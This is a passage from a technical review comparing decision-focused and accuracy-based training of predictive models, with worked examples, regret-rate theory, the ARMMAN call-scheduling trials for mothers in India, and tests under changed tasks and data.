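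Direct minimization ignores information that doesn't change a decision. The day with a reading of 0.7 doesn't help choose between thresholds of 0 and 0.1, because the van takes A under both. For least squares, that day is as informative as any other, because x − Y averages θ at every reading.

A rough calculation gives the size of the loss. Moving the threshold from 0 to θ raises the true average cost by θ²/2. It also changes the route on about nθ/2 of the past days, and the noise on those days shifts the measured average cost by about σ√(2θ/n). The dispatcher can rule out a threshold only when the increase in true cost is larger than this shift, which requires θ to exceed about 2(σ²/n)^(1/3). The error in the threshold therefore shrinks like n^(−1/3), and regret, which is proportional to the square of that error, shrinks like n^(−2/3).

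Hu and colleagues simulated the problem 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048, with σ = 1. On a log-log plot of regret against sample size, where the slope gives the exponent, the fitted slopes were −1.02 for least squares and −0.669 for direct minimization. At those slopes, 64 times as much data cuts regret by a factor of about 70 for least squares and 16 for direct minimization.

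The difference remains even without noise. Least squares then finds θ exactly from a single day. Direct minimization still leaves the threshold undetermined between two neighboring readings, and its regret falls only as 1/n².

### How near-ties affect the rate

Hu and colleagues prove a general version for decisions with linear costs and linear constraints, provided that the model family contains the true average costs and isn't too complex. The rates depend on how often the best two decisions nearly tie. Their condition is that the share of cases in which the next-best decision costs at most δ more than the best must shrink at least as fast as some power of δ. In symbols,

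P(0 < Δ(X) ≤ δ) ≤ (γδ/B)^α for every δ > 0

Here Δ(X) is the gap in expected cost between the best decision and the next-best corner of the feasible set, B is a bound on the size of a decision, and γ and α are constants. A larger α means near-ties are rarer. In the van example, the gap is 2|x|. It is at most δ on a share δ/2 of days, so α is 1. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) notes that α is generally 1 when the features are continuous and the costs well behaved, and infinite when the features are discrete.

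Apart from logarithmic factors, the bounds on average regret shrink as

- n^(−(1+α)/2) for least squares,
- n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for direct regret minimization.

With α = 1, the exponents are −1 and −2/3, as in the simulation. With α = 2, they are −3/2 and −3/4. With α = 0, which allows any number of near-ties, both are −1/2. Earlier theory covered only this worst case, so it showed no difference between the two methods.

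Least-squares prediction errors are typically about 1/√n, so they change the decision only where the gap is about that small. Gaps that small occur in a share of cases proportional to n^(−α/2), and each wrong decision is worse than the best one by about n^(−1/2). Multiplying the two gives the exponent in the least-squares rate. The argument holds only if errors are small at almost every feature value, since a low average error could hide large errors near the ties. Hu and colleagues show that this condition generally holds for linear models and decision trees.

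They also prove that for any method that relies only on the best decision rule being in its family, there is some problem on which it can't beat the slower rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Least squares avoids this limit by also assuming that the cost model is right.

### When the model is wrong

That assumption can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose congestion adds 0.8 to Y whenever the reading is above 0.5, but the dispatcher still fits x − θ. A quarter of days have such readings, so the least-squares estimate converges to −0.8 × 0.25 = −0.2. The van then wrongly takes A for readings between −0.2 and 0, and collecting more data does not remove the resulting regret of 0.02. Direct minimization still finds the right threshold, because the congestion affects only days when A was already the better route.

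The table gives approximate average regret in thousandths, calculated with σ = 1. The figures for direct minimization use a large-sample approximation of 0.53/n^(2/3).

| Past days | Direct minimization | Least squares, no congestion | Least squares, congestion adds 0.08 | Least squares, congestion adds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 2.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 20 |

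When congestion adds 0.8, the two methods perform about equally with 100 days of data, and direct minimization is far better with more. When congestion adds 0.08, least squares does better until the dispatcher has about 130,000 days of data, even though its model is wrong.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar reversal for nonlinear costs. Its accuracy training uses maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. When the model family is right and there is enough data, regret under accuracy training is no more likely to exceed any given level than regret under decision-focused training.

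Accuracy training wins here because regret near the best decision is roughly quadratic in the parameter error, so a lower-variance estimate gives lower average regret. By the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the lowest large-sample variance that a standard estimator can achieve. Suppose the shop from the newsvendor problem knows the spread of its normally distributed demand but not the mean. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean by averaging all past demand, then adds a fixed amount to reach the 80% quantile. Decision-focused training picks the order that would have cost the least on past days, which is the 80% quantile of the sample. With a large sample, the second order has about twice the variance of the first, and so about twice the average regret. Both regrets shrink as 1/n with sample size n, so accuracy training lowers regret here only by a constant factor.

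If the model family doesn't contain the true model, regret generally doesn't go to zero under either method. Decision-focused training approaches the lowest regret that any member of the family can achieve. Accuracy training approaches the regret of the member that fits the data best, which is often higher and never lower.

### Measuring how wrong the model is

Taken literally, the 2023 result means that the preferred method switches as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. In their 2025 paper on misspecification, Elmachtoub and colleagues call this "discontinuous" and instead measure how much the error matters. Their main measure, also written δ, is how much worse the decisions from accuracy training would be than those from decision-focused training if both had unlimited data. A second measure is how far the true distribution is from the model family.

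They split regret into a constant, a term that shrinks as 1/√n and a term that shrinks as 1/n. Decision-focused training is never worse on the first two. It converges to the parameters with the lowest regret in that family, where a small error in the parameters barely changes regret. Accuracy training may converge to parameters where the same error changes regret more, but it can have the smaller 1/n term because its estimates vary less. If δ is large or there is a lot of data, the first two terms dominate and decision-focused training does better. If the model is nearly right, accuracy training makes very large regrets less likely. Between these cases, the theory gives no general ranking.

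*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* compares the size of the misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√n. In the van example, congestion that adds 0.08 moves the least-squares threshold by 0.02, which is also the typical sampling error at 2,500 days. The paper calls such cases balanced and shows that accuracy training then has the lowest variance but the largest bias, so either method can win. Here, direct minimization overtakes accuracy training much later than 2,500 days because it also learns at a slower rate.

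The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If light traffic also subtracted 0.8 from Y for readings below −0.5, the two errors would cancel in the average, and least squares would again give the right threshold. The paper gives general conditions under which a wrong model has almost no effect on the decision, so a poor fit to the data is not enough reason to train on regret.

### Large flexible networks

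A large neural network can approximate almost any relation, so it is rarely wrong in the way a straight line can be, but it is never exactly right because it learns from limited data. The theorems above don't cover this case well. In their 2023 analysis, Elmachtoub and colleagues assume that a single setting of the parameters is best and, in the simplest version, that there are no more parameters than decision variables. A large network may have millions of parameters and many settings that give identical predictions.

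The most relevant experiment is a shortest-path test by Hu and colleagues on a 5-by-5 grid, with up to 1,000 training cases. The true costs were a fifth-degree polynomial of five features. They used SPO+ as the decision-focused method, because minimizing regret directly was too hard to compute, and compared it with least squares on three model families:

- With the correct polynomial terms, least squares had lower regret.
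- With a straight-line model, SPO+ had lower regret, but its results could still be poor in absolute terms.
- With a flexible kernel model, which predicts from similarity to past cases, least squares had lower regret and did only slightly worse than with the correct terms.

Like a large network, the kernel model could approximate the true costs closely but never match them exactly. The comparison is weakened because SPO+ was so slow on this model that Hu and colleagues had to switch to a faster training algorithm above 500 cases, which may have made SPO+ less accurate. Elmachtoub and Grigas's random forests, which matched a linear SPO+ model given enough data, also support training for accuracy.

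This suggests that squared error is a reasonable default for a large network with plenty of data and a linear decision objective. But that conclusion extrapolates from evidence on small models. It also doesn't apply to nonlinear objectives, where the planner may need the full distribution of outcomes. For example, a larger network wouldn't have corrected the error distribution that Donti and colleagues built into their electricity scheduler.

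### Losses that mix prediction error and regret

In practice, a team seldom knows how wrong its model is, so one response is to train on both losses. The simplest version minimizes

(1 − β) × prediction loss + β × decision loss

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. The prediction loss supplies a gradient where the decision loss is flat, while the decision loss steers the remaining errors to where they do less harm.

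Choosing β is difficult because the two gradients can differ greatly in size. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured both gradients on the task of allocating an advertising budget across websites. The prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times longer than the decision gradient, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions. Suppose the prediction gradient is (100, 0) and the decision gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (99.4, 0.8), and a small training step in the opposite direction to this sum would make decisions worse.

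Jeon and colleagues therefore rescale both gradients to length 1 before adding them, which here gives (0.4, 0.8). A small step against this combined gradient lowers both losses. They then set the combined gradient's length to the geometric mean of the two original lengths, which is 10 here. In a second version, the weight on the prediction gradient fades after about 50 passes through the training data, so training ends on the decision loss.

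They compared these methods on five tasks using small networks with one hidden layer. In the table, 0 is the best possible regret and 1 is the regret of a deliberately bad decision. In the harder advertising task, the network also has to predict 500 randomly generated click rates.

| Training | Knapsack, equal item weights | Knapsack, varied item weights | Advertising | Advertising, harder | Portfolio |
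|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.258 | 0.360 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Decision loss only | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.517 |
| Mixed, β = 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.219 | 0.380 | 0.533 | 0.512 |
| Mixed, β = 0.99 | 0.114 | 0.248 | 0.184 | 0.338 | 0.520 |
| Rescaled gradients, constant weight | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.504 |

On the first knapsack task, training on an equal mixture of the prediction and decision losses gave about a third of the regret of training on the better one alone. The reported uncertainty for each single loss was about 0.3, larger than its average regret, so a few failed runs may account for much of the difference. On the advertising tasks, the equal mixture did far worse than the decision loss alone, as expected if the prediction gradient dominated. Rescaling fixed this. On the portfolio task, the methods' results were too close to rank with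 confidence.

The fading version performed almost the same as the constant one, so these tests give little reason to prefer it. Jeon and colleagues prove that the constant version converges to a point where no small change can lower both losses at once, but regret can still be high at such a point.

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, build information about the decision into the prediction loss itself. With linear costs, regret doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, but it grows in proportion to the true costs. They therefore train the model to predict only the direction of the cost list, and give each case a weight equal to the list's length:

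loss = ‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²

For true costs of (10, 9.5), the length is about 13.8 and the target is (0.725, 0.689). A day when both routes cost ten times as much has the same target but ten times the weight. With an unrestricted model and unlimited data, the best prediction under this loss points in the same direction as the average costs. It therefore leads to the right decision.

The method never runs the optimizer during training. On the shortest-path grid, it was 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods Wan and Liu tested. Its regret was lower than theirs when the linear model was nearly right, and competitive when the model was badly wrong. It also beat squared error on a knapsack problem with two capacity limits, especially with 100 to 400 training cases. However, the loss doesn't account for which decisions are allowed. Two days with the same true costs and the same prediction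 error get the same loss, even if a road closure means the error changes the route on only one of them.

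## A trial of decision-trained call scheduling for mothers in India

In the experiments described so far, researchers could calculate the regret of any decision because they eventually knew how every alternative would have turned out. A health program that phones a woman never learns what she would have done without the call. ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, has this problem in its mMitra program, which sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and about 22% drop out of the program within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they have time to call only a small share each week.

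ARMMAN and a group of AI researchers built software called SAHELI to choose whom to phone. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) review the project, which ran from 2020 to 2025. ARMMAN began using the software in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. The first version used two-stage training, and a decision-focused version later replaced it.

### Ranking women by the value of a call

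Each week, the software classifies each woman as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. Her chance of being engaged the next week depends on her current state and on whether a health worker calls her. The upstream model predicts four probabilities for each woman, one for each state with and without a call, from registration data such as age, income, education and stage of pregnancy.

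Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm", a term taken from the levers of slot machines, and calling her is "pulling" the arm. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's state can change even if nobody calls her. An exact solution is infeasible to compute because 3,000 women can be in 2^3000 combinations of states. The software instead gives each woman a score, called the Whittle index, and health workers call the women with the highest scores.

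To define the index, suppose the planner earns 1 point for each week a woman is engaged, plus a bonus for each week nobody calls her. The Whittle index is the smallest bonus that makes not calling her as good as calling her. For a woman who isn't engaged, it has a simple formula if later weeks count as much as earlier ones and a call would help her at least as much now as when she is engaged:

index = (q₁ − q₀) / (1 − (r₀ − q₀))

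q₁ and q₀ are her chances of being engaged next week with and without a call, and r₀ is the chance that an engaged woman like her stays engaged without one. The numerator is the immediate effect of the call. Dividing by the denominator multiplies that effect by the average number of engaged weeks she gains from being engaged now. The following example compares two women who are not currently engaged.

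| Chance of being engaged next week | Woman A | Woman B |
|---|---|---|
| Not engaged, no call (q₀) | 10% | 50% |
| Not engaged, call (q₁) | 40% | 90% |
| Engaged, no call (r₀) | 90% | 60% |
| Engaged, call | 95% | 95% |
| Whittle index | 1.5 | 0.44 |

A call has a larger immediate effect on woman B (40 percentage points) than on woman A (30). But B often starts listening again on her own and often stops again, so being engaged now adds only 1.1 weeks of engagement for her. For A it adds 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5 weeks, so the health worker should call A. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) simulated populations that mixed women who rarely return without a call with women who usually do, in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. In those simulations, a planner who looked only one week ahead could do worse than one who called women at random.

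The principle holds even though the system discounts later weeks. As with the choice of routes, a prediction error matters only if it changes who gets a call.

### Training on likelihood or on estimated engagement

In two-stage training, researchers fit a neural network by maximum likelihood to the state changes in past data. Most of that data comes from weeks without a call, so it provides plenty of evidence about q₀ and r₀ but little about q₁, even though the index depends directly on the difference between q₁ and q₀.

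Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out how to train the same kind of network on the engagement its call schedule would produce. Here too the decision changes only in jumps, when a woman's index crosses the cutoff for a call. During training, they therefore replace the cutoff with a soft selection, in which each woman's probability of being called rises gradually with her index.

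They also needed to know how the index changes with the four probabilities. Programs usually find the index by trial and error, which provides no gradient, but Wang and colleagues show that it solves a set of linear equations and can be differentiated. In the example above, raising woman A's q₁ from 40% to 41% raises her index from 1.5 to 1.55. Their method's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of women, whereas earlier decision-focused methods failed with 30 women.

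The last step is to estimate how much engagement a new schedule would have produced, using records from a different schedule. Wang and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives more weight to past records that match the new schedule. Suppose staff called 18 of 639 women at random each week, the ratio in their study. If the new schedule would certainly include a particular woman, and staff did call her that week, her record gets a weight of 639/18, or 35.5. If staff didn't call her, the weight is zero, because her record doesn't show how she responds to a call. The weights multiply from week to week.

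Such estimates are noisy. If one woman happened to start listening after a call, calls to similar women can look very effective, and a network trained to maximize the estimate will tend to favor calling them. Wang and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing by the total weight. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each past call, but the calls went out in a fixed order, so Wang and colleagues have to assume these probabilities.

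In *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) measured how unreliable a related form of reweighting can be. They compared two policies in a one-step simulation based on records of tuberculosis patients. When staff could reach 3% of patients, reweighting cut the variance of the estimated difference from 49 to 0.5. When staff could reach 25%, the policies agreed on fewer patients, and reweighting raised the variance from 49 to 78.

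Wang and colleagues tested both training methods on held-out data from an earlier ARMMAN study, with 18 calls a week for seven weeks. Two-stage training had the lower prediction loss, but its 126 calls led to about 15 more messages heard than making no calls, which was no better than calling women at random. Decision-focused training had a slightly higher prediction loss but led to about 50 more messages heard than making no calls. Nobody placed these calls, so the figures are estimates, of the same kind that the decision-focused network was trained to maximize. Decision-focused training also did better in a simulator that Wang and colleagues built from the observed changes of state as a check. The simulator is less noisy than the estimates, but it needs assumptions about how women who never received a call would have responded to one.

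The two methods also selected different women. Of those selected by decision-focused training, 2.8% had already given birth, compared with 13% for two-stage training. The pregnant women selected by decision-focused training were earlier in their pregnancies. Incomes didn't differ significantly, and 94% of the women selected by both methods were below the poverty line.

### Two randomized trials

Mate, Madaan and colleagues had already tested a two-stage system on 23,003 women in 2021. Because few women had received calls, the researchers grouped past participants who behaved similarly into 40 clusters and pooled the data within each cluster. For seven weeks, one group received an average of 225 calls a week, with the recipients chosen by Whittle index. A second group received the same number in order of enrollment, and a third received no calls from this scheme.

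The researchers measured the result in engagement drops. A woman who was engaged at the start adds one drop for each later week she is not engaged, and a woman who was not engaged at the start subtracts one for each week she is. The total is therefore the net number of weeks of listening lost. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Calls chosen by Whittle index prevented 622 of them, or 32% (p = 0.044), and calls in order of enrollment prevented 101, or 5% (p = 0.74). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. Comparing the two calling methods directly gave a p-value of 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

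In the first week, every call scheduled by the index went to a woman who was not engaged, compared with 64% of calls in the enrollment-order group. By week seven, 31.2% of those women were engaged, compared with 13.7% in the other group.

The next trial, described by Verma, Mate and colleagues in *Case Study*, compared two-stage with decision-focused training. They divided 9,000 women who had registered between April and June 2022 into three groups of 3,000, balanced on background and initial engagement. Two groups received 300 calls a week for six weeks, with a different method scheduling each group's calls, and the third received none. The researchers then followed all three groups for another four weeks.

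| | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, out of 1,765 | 560 | 181 |
| Share prevented | 31.7% | 10.3% |
| p-value against no calls | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Average error in predicted probabilities, all women | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Same, women most worth calling | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Prediction loss, all women | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Same, women most worth calling | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of top-ranked women who were truly among the best to call | 41% | 22% |

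Both counts of prevented drops are relative to the group without calls. The 2026 review implies that decision-focused scheduling prevented 560 more drops than two-stage scheduling, but the difference was 379.

Verma and colleagues tested each method against no calls, but did not report a test comparing the two methods on engagement drops. Their figures allow a rough one. Decision-focused scheduling prevented 0.19 drops per woman and two-stage scheduling prevented 0.06, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.085 for each. If the difference of 0.13 has a similar standard error, its p-value is about 0.14. The trial therefore gives good evidence that decision-focused scheduling is better than making no calls, but weaker evidence that it is better than two-stage scheduling.

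The difference between the two trials' results is another reason for caution. The two-stage system prevented about 0.39 drops per call in 2021 but only 0.10 in 2022, when the decision-focused system prevented 0.31. The women, the length of follow-up and the details of the two-stage model all differed, but evidently results can vary as much between trials as between training methods.

Verma and colleagues directly compared how women's listening changed in the two weeks after a call under each method. Average listening time per message rose by 17 seconds in the decision-focused group and 7 seconds in the two-stage group, a statistically significant difference. But the methods chose different women to call. If one method tended to pick women who were having an unusually bad week, those women would have improved more even without a call.

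Decision-focused training made predictions less accurate overall, as the prediction scores in the table show. If the prediction loss is an average per weekly change of state, always predicting 50% would score 0.69. The decision-focused model scored 0.79 over all women, so its probabilities were less accurate than that constant guess, and health workers shouldn't read them as a woman's chance of listening. However, the model was slightly more accurate than the two-stage model for the women most worth calling, and it ranked women better. The "true" values used in these comparisons are estimates from the trial. With 1,800 calls for 3,000 women, at least 40% of each treated group never received a call, so the researchers could not directly observe how those women would have responded.

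The standard tests in both trials also have a flaw, which Boehmer, Nair and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*. The tests assume that women's outcomes are independent, but women in a group compete for a fixed number of calls, so whether one woman gets a call depends on who else is in her group. Nobody had shown that the tests' p-values were valid without that assumption. Most women also receive no call in a given week under any schedule, and random changes in their listening add noise to the comparison.

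Boehmer and colleagues instead compare the women whom staff called with the women in the no-call group whom the same policy would have chosen. They prove that this comparison gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. Using it to reanalyze the 2022 trial, they confirmed that ARMMAN's deployed method improved engagement. Mate, Wilder and colleagues reduced the noise in their estimate for the 2021 trial by averaging over women who could have swapped groups without changing anyone's calls. Their estimate of the drops prevented by the two-stage system rose from 622 to 815. The true number is unknown, and Boehmer and colleagues note that the averaging method does not provide confidence intervals.

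### From listening to health

Both training methods use listening as a proxy for health. Google Research's *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* (2022) reports that regular listening is highly correlated with better outcomes, including a 36% increase in women who know why iron tablets matter. But women who listen regularly may differ from others in other ways, so an extra week of listening prompted by a call may improve outcomes less than the correlation suggests. The engagement score also gives every week the same value, whether the message is about early pregnancy or newborn care. A schedule can therefore be optimal by this score while calling few women who have given birth, and so miss mothers who need advice on infant care. Decision-focused training can't correct this because it maximizes the same score.

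Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested whether the calls changed health behavior. They randomly assigned 34,453 women, in three cohorts by registration date, to a group that could receive calls scheduled by the decision-focused system or a group that received none. The system selected 4,495 women in each group, but health workers called only those in the first. Months later, interviewers who didn't know each woman's group surveyed 701 women who had received calls and 850 from the other group. The researchers then matched women with similar Whittle indexes.

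Listening rose by 3.6% among the selected women in the call group and fell by 8.5% among their counterparts. Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three survey results from the first two cohorts.

| Survey result | No calls | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Reported a birth weight of 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

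They describe all three results as statistically significant, although the one for iron misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They made 22 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average. A strict correction for 22 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the three is that low. They found no significant difference in the third cohort, which they attribute to those women already listening more.

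The difference in the birth-weight result may reflect heavier babies rather than better-informed mothers. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the result as a measure of the mother's knowledge, but about 99% of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. The scoring counts only a weight of 2.5 or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight would lose the point.

Another difference between the groups could make the calls look more effective than they were. The survey of the call group included only the women who answered their call, about 77% of those selected, while the other group included women who would not have answered. Women who answer the phone may also be more likely to follow health advice, and matching on the Whittle index may not remove that difference. An earlier survey, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024),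 included selected women whether or not they had answered, which dilutes the measured effect of the calls but keeps the groups comparable. The results of that survey were inconclusive.

The comparison group received no calls, so the study measures the combined effect of phoning women and choosing whom to phone. Two-stage scheduling, or even random calls, might have improved health behavior as much. To find out, ARMMAN would have to survey women called under each method.

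## Decision-trained models when the task changes

The decision-focused model in ARMMAN's 2022 trial produced inaccurate probabilities, but this did no harm while health workers used the model only to choose whom to call. The same probabilities could have been badly wrong as a forecast of how many women would be listening the next month.

A model can have zero regret even when its predicted costs are on the wrong scale, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the decision. Suppose a model predicts costs of 30 and 28.5 for routes A and B, which really cost 10 and 9.5. The van correctly takes B. Then a toll road with a known cost of 15 opens. The planner compares 15 with the predicted 28.5 and sends the van down the toll road, with a regret of 5.5.

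The predictions can also contain errors that cancel out in the decision used for training. Suppose a van drives from the northwest corner of a city block to the southeast corner, and each street costs the same to drive in either direction.

| Side of the block | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 1 |
| East | 3 | 5 |
| South | 3 | 3 |
| West | 4 | 4 |

The van can take the north and east sides, at a total cost of 6, or the west and south sides, at 7. The model predicts both totals correctly, so regret is zero and training on regret leaves its predictions unchanged. The task then changes, and the van has to drive from the southwest corner to the northeast. The west and north sides cost 7 and the south and east sides cost 6, but the model predicts 5 and 8, so the van takes the more expensive route. Training on squared error would have penalized the errors in the predicted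 costs of individual sides from the start.

### Changing the trip, the budget or the trading rules

Lee and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on their 5-by-5 grid. They trained each model for trips from the northwest corner to the southeast. They then used its predictions, without retraining, for trips between the other two corners, with the north–south streets running the opposite way. The process that generated the road costs stayed the same. The table gives regret as a percentage of the cost of the best routes. A higher power means the linear model is further from the true relation.

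| Training method | Original trip, power 2 | New trip, power 2 | Original trip, power 8 | New trip, power 8 | Squared prediction error, power 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.135 | 0.14 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 4.59 |
| PEAR | 0.104 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 5.23 |
| DBB | 0.509 | 3.59 | 14.8 | 31.1 | 5.65 |
| Random perturbation (PFYL) | 0.177 | 9.38 | 5.2 | 32.3 | 5.64 |
| SPO+ | 0.120 | 9.38 | 4.4 | 43.4 | 6.24 |
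| LAVA | 0.104 | 16.84 | 6.2 | 123.4 | 7.89 |

At a power of 8, SPO+'s regret rose from 4.4% to 43.4%, while the regret of the model trained on squared error stayed at about 15%. LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the best ones. The results at a power of 2 weigh more heavily against decision-focused training, because the linear model was nearly right there. SPO+ had gained almost nothing on the original trip, yet its regret on the new trip was nearly 80 times as high.

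Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-trained models "memorize optimal paths rather than learning transferable cost structure", whereas squared error weights all road segments equally. A model can fail even without memorizing a path, as in the city block example, because errors that cancel on one trip can add up on another.

Prediction error would have been a useful warning of high regret on the new trip. At a power of 8, it ranks the methods in almost the same order as their regret on that trip, although it is a poor guide to their regret on the original one. The two rankings agree less closely at a power of 2, where PFYL had the largest prediction error but lower regret than LAVA. Part of PFYL's error may come from predictions that are all too high or too low by the same factor, which would not affect the choice of route.

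PEAR held up best among the decision-trained methods. This may be because it adds back some of the prediction error that the regret gradient leaves out, but Lee and colleagues didn't vary how much it adds back in the tests with changed constraints.

The knapsack results were more mixed. The models learned to predict item values for a knapsack that could hold half the total weight of the 100 items. Lee and colleagues then changed the capacity. These are the regrets at a power of 8, in percent:

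| Training method | Capacity 30% | 50% (training) | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.25 | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 1.98 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 3.07 |
| PFYL | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 3.31 |
| DBB | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.85 | 4.26 |
| LAVA | 7.20 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 5.40 |
| PEAR | 1.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

When the capacity fell to 30%, regret under squared error rose by about 2 percentage points, more than under any decision-trained method except LAVA. But squared error had started with the highest regret, and its proportional increase was the smallest. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that packing depends on how items rank, not on their exact values, and that decision-focused training captures the ranking better.

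That can't be the whole explanation, because a good ranking would work at any capacity, yet at 90% capacity, training on squared error beat every decision-trained method except PEAR. A planner who could split items would pack them in order of value per unit of weight until the knapsack was full, so only the order near the cutoff affects the result. Training at 50% capacity does little to correct a model's ranking of the worst items, which matters at 90%.

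The third test used the portfolios of S&P 100 shares. The planner could only buy shares during training, but Lee and colleagues then allowed short-selling, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. Before the change, squared error had higher regret than all three decision-trained methods. With short positions of up to 10% of the portfolio allowed in each share, squared error had the lowest regret, at 119.9%, compared with 124.1% for PEAR and about 129.5% for the other two. With a limit of 100%, regret was 138.3% for squared error and 153.4% to 167.6% for the decision-trained methods.

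A planner who can only buy gives a weak share zero weight, however far its price will fall. Training on that planner's decisions therefore does little to improve forecasts of the worst shares. When the planner can also short-sell, those forecasts determine some of the largest positions. The differences between methods were smaller here than on the grid, and Lee and colleagues think this is because all three decision-trained methods compute similar gradients.

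All of these tests reused a model without retraining it. A team that can retrain for each new task avoids most of the problem. The risk is greatest when one team publishes predictions and others use them for new tasks.

### Training for changes in the data

The data can also change while the decision stays the same. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) studies an operator who sets the computing capacity of a language-model service from a forecast of its workload. Too little capacity means rejected requests or shortened answers, and too much wastes electricity. The researchers trained forecasters on conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure service in 2023, then tested them on seven sets of traffic, including programming requests and data from 2024.

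Their remedy is distributionally robust training, which prepares a model for the worst data it might plausibly meet. It chooses the predictor by solving

minimize over predictors [ maximize over P within distance ε of the training data (average decision cost under P) ]

In each round, a search finds workloads that lead the current forecaster to especially bad decisions, and the forecaster then trains on them. The budget ε limits how much these workloads can differ from the training data.

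The result depends on the distance measure. Under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the search can only give more weight to workloads already in the training data. The Wasserstein distance allows new workloads, but the exact problem is usually intractable and approximations can be too conservative. Wen and colleagues instead generate new workloads with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They keep these workloads realistic by requiring the diffusion model to still fit the training data.

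Regret here is the share of the best achievable net benefit that the operator loses.

| Decision-focused training | 2023 conversations | 2024 conversations | 2024 code | Average of seven sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.130 | 0.100 | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.683 |
| With some data randomly blanked out | 0.097 | 0.071 | 0.465 | 0.277 | 0.522 |
| Robust, KL divergence | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.261 | 0.507 |
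| Robust, Wasserstein distance | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.627 | 0.335 | 0.689 |
| Robust, diffusion model | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0.278 | 0.164 | 0.314 |

The diffusion method cut average regret by more than half. It also cut regret on new 2023 conversations, where the data had barely changed, so some of the benefit probably comes from more varied training data. Robust training does not always help, since the Wasserstein version did slightly worse than ordinary training on the worst set.

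The decision loss itself contributed little. When Wen and colleagues kept the diffusion method but trained the forecaster on squared error, performance was about 6% worse on average and slightly better on three of the seven sets. The comparison doesn't include squared error without robust training, so it can't show whether decision-focused models are more fragile than accuracy-trained ones when the data change.

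Training with the diffusion method took 4,900 seconds, compared with about 2,100 for ordinary training, and used 6.8 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of less than 35 megabytes. The finished forecaster doesn't need the extra time or memory. The budget ε is harder to deal with, because a team has to set it before knowing how far the workload will move. Performance was best when ε was about 0.03. With a smaller value, the forecaster stayed too close to its training data, and with a larger one, it was trained for workloads that didn't occur.

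The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its harm. The 2024 conversations were much further from the training data than the new 2023 conversations, yet the ordinary forecaster had lower regret on them. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) propose to test whether the best decision has changed, rather than whether the data have. In their example of a city divided into two police districts, even growth in demand changes the data but not the best boundary, while a move in demand from one neighborhood to another may require a new boundary.

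Their test, RADAR, first infers how the planner weighed competing goals, such as response time and officers' workload, from the plan the planner chose. It then uses half of the new data to find a better plan and the other half to compare the costs of the two plans. The split matters because the new plan would look too good on the data used to choose it. The test recommends a new plan if

√m × (average extra cost of the old plan − tolerance) / (standard deviation of the extra cost)

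exceeds a cutoff, where m is the number of cases in the second half. Suppose the old plan costs 0.3 more on average over 400 cases, with a standard deviation of 2, and the city tolerates an extra cost of 0.1. The statistic is 20 × 0.2 / 2 = 2, above the usual 5% cutoff of 1.64, so the city should redraw the boundary.

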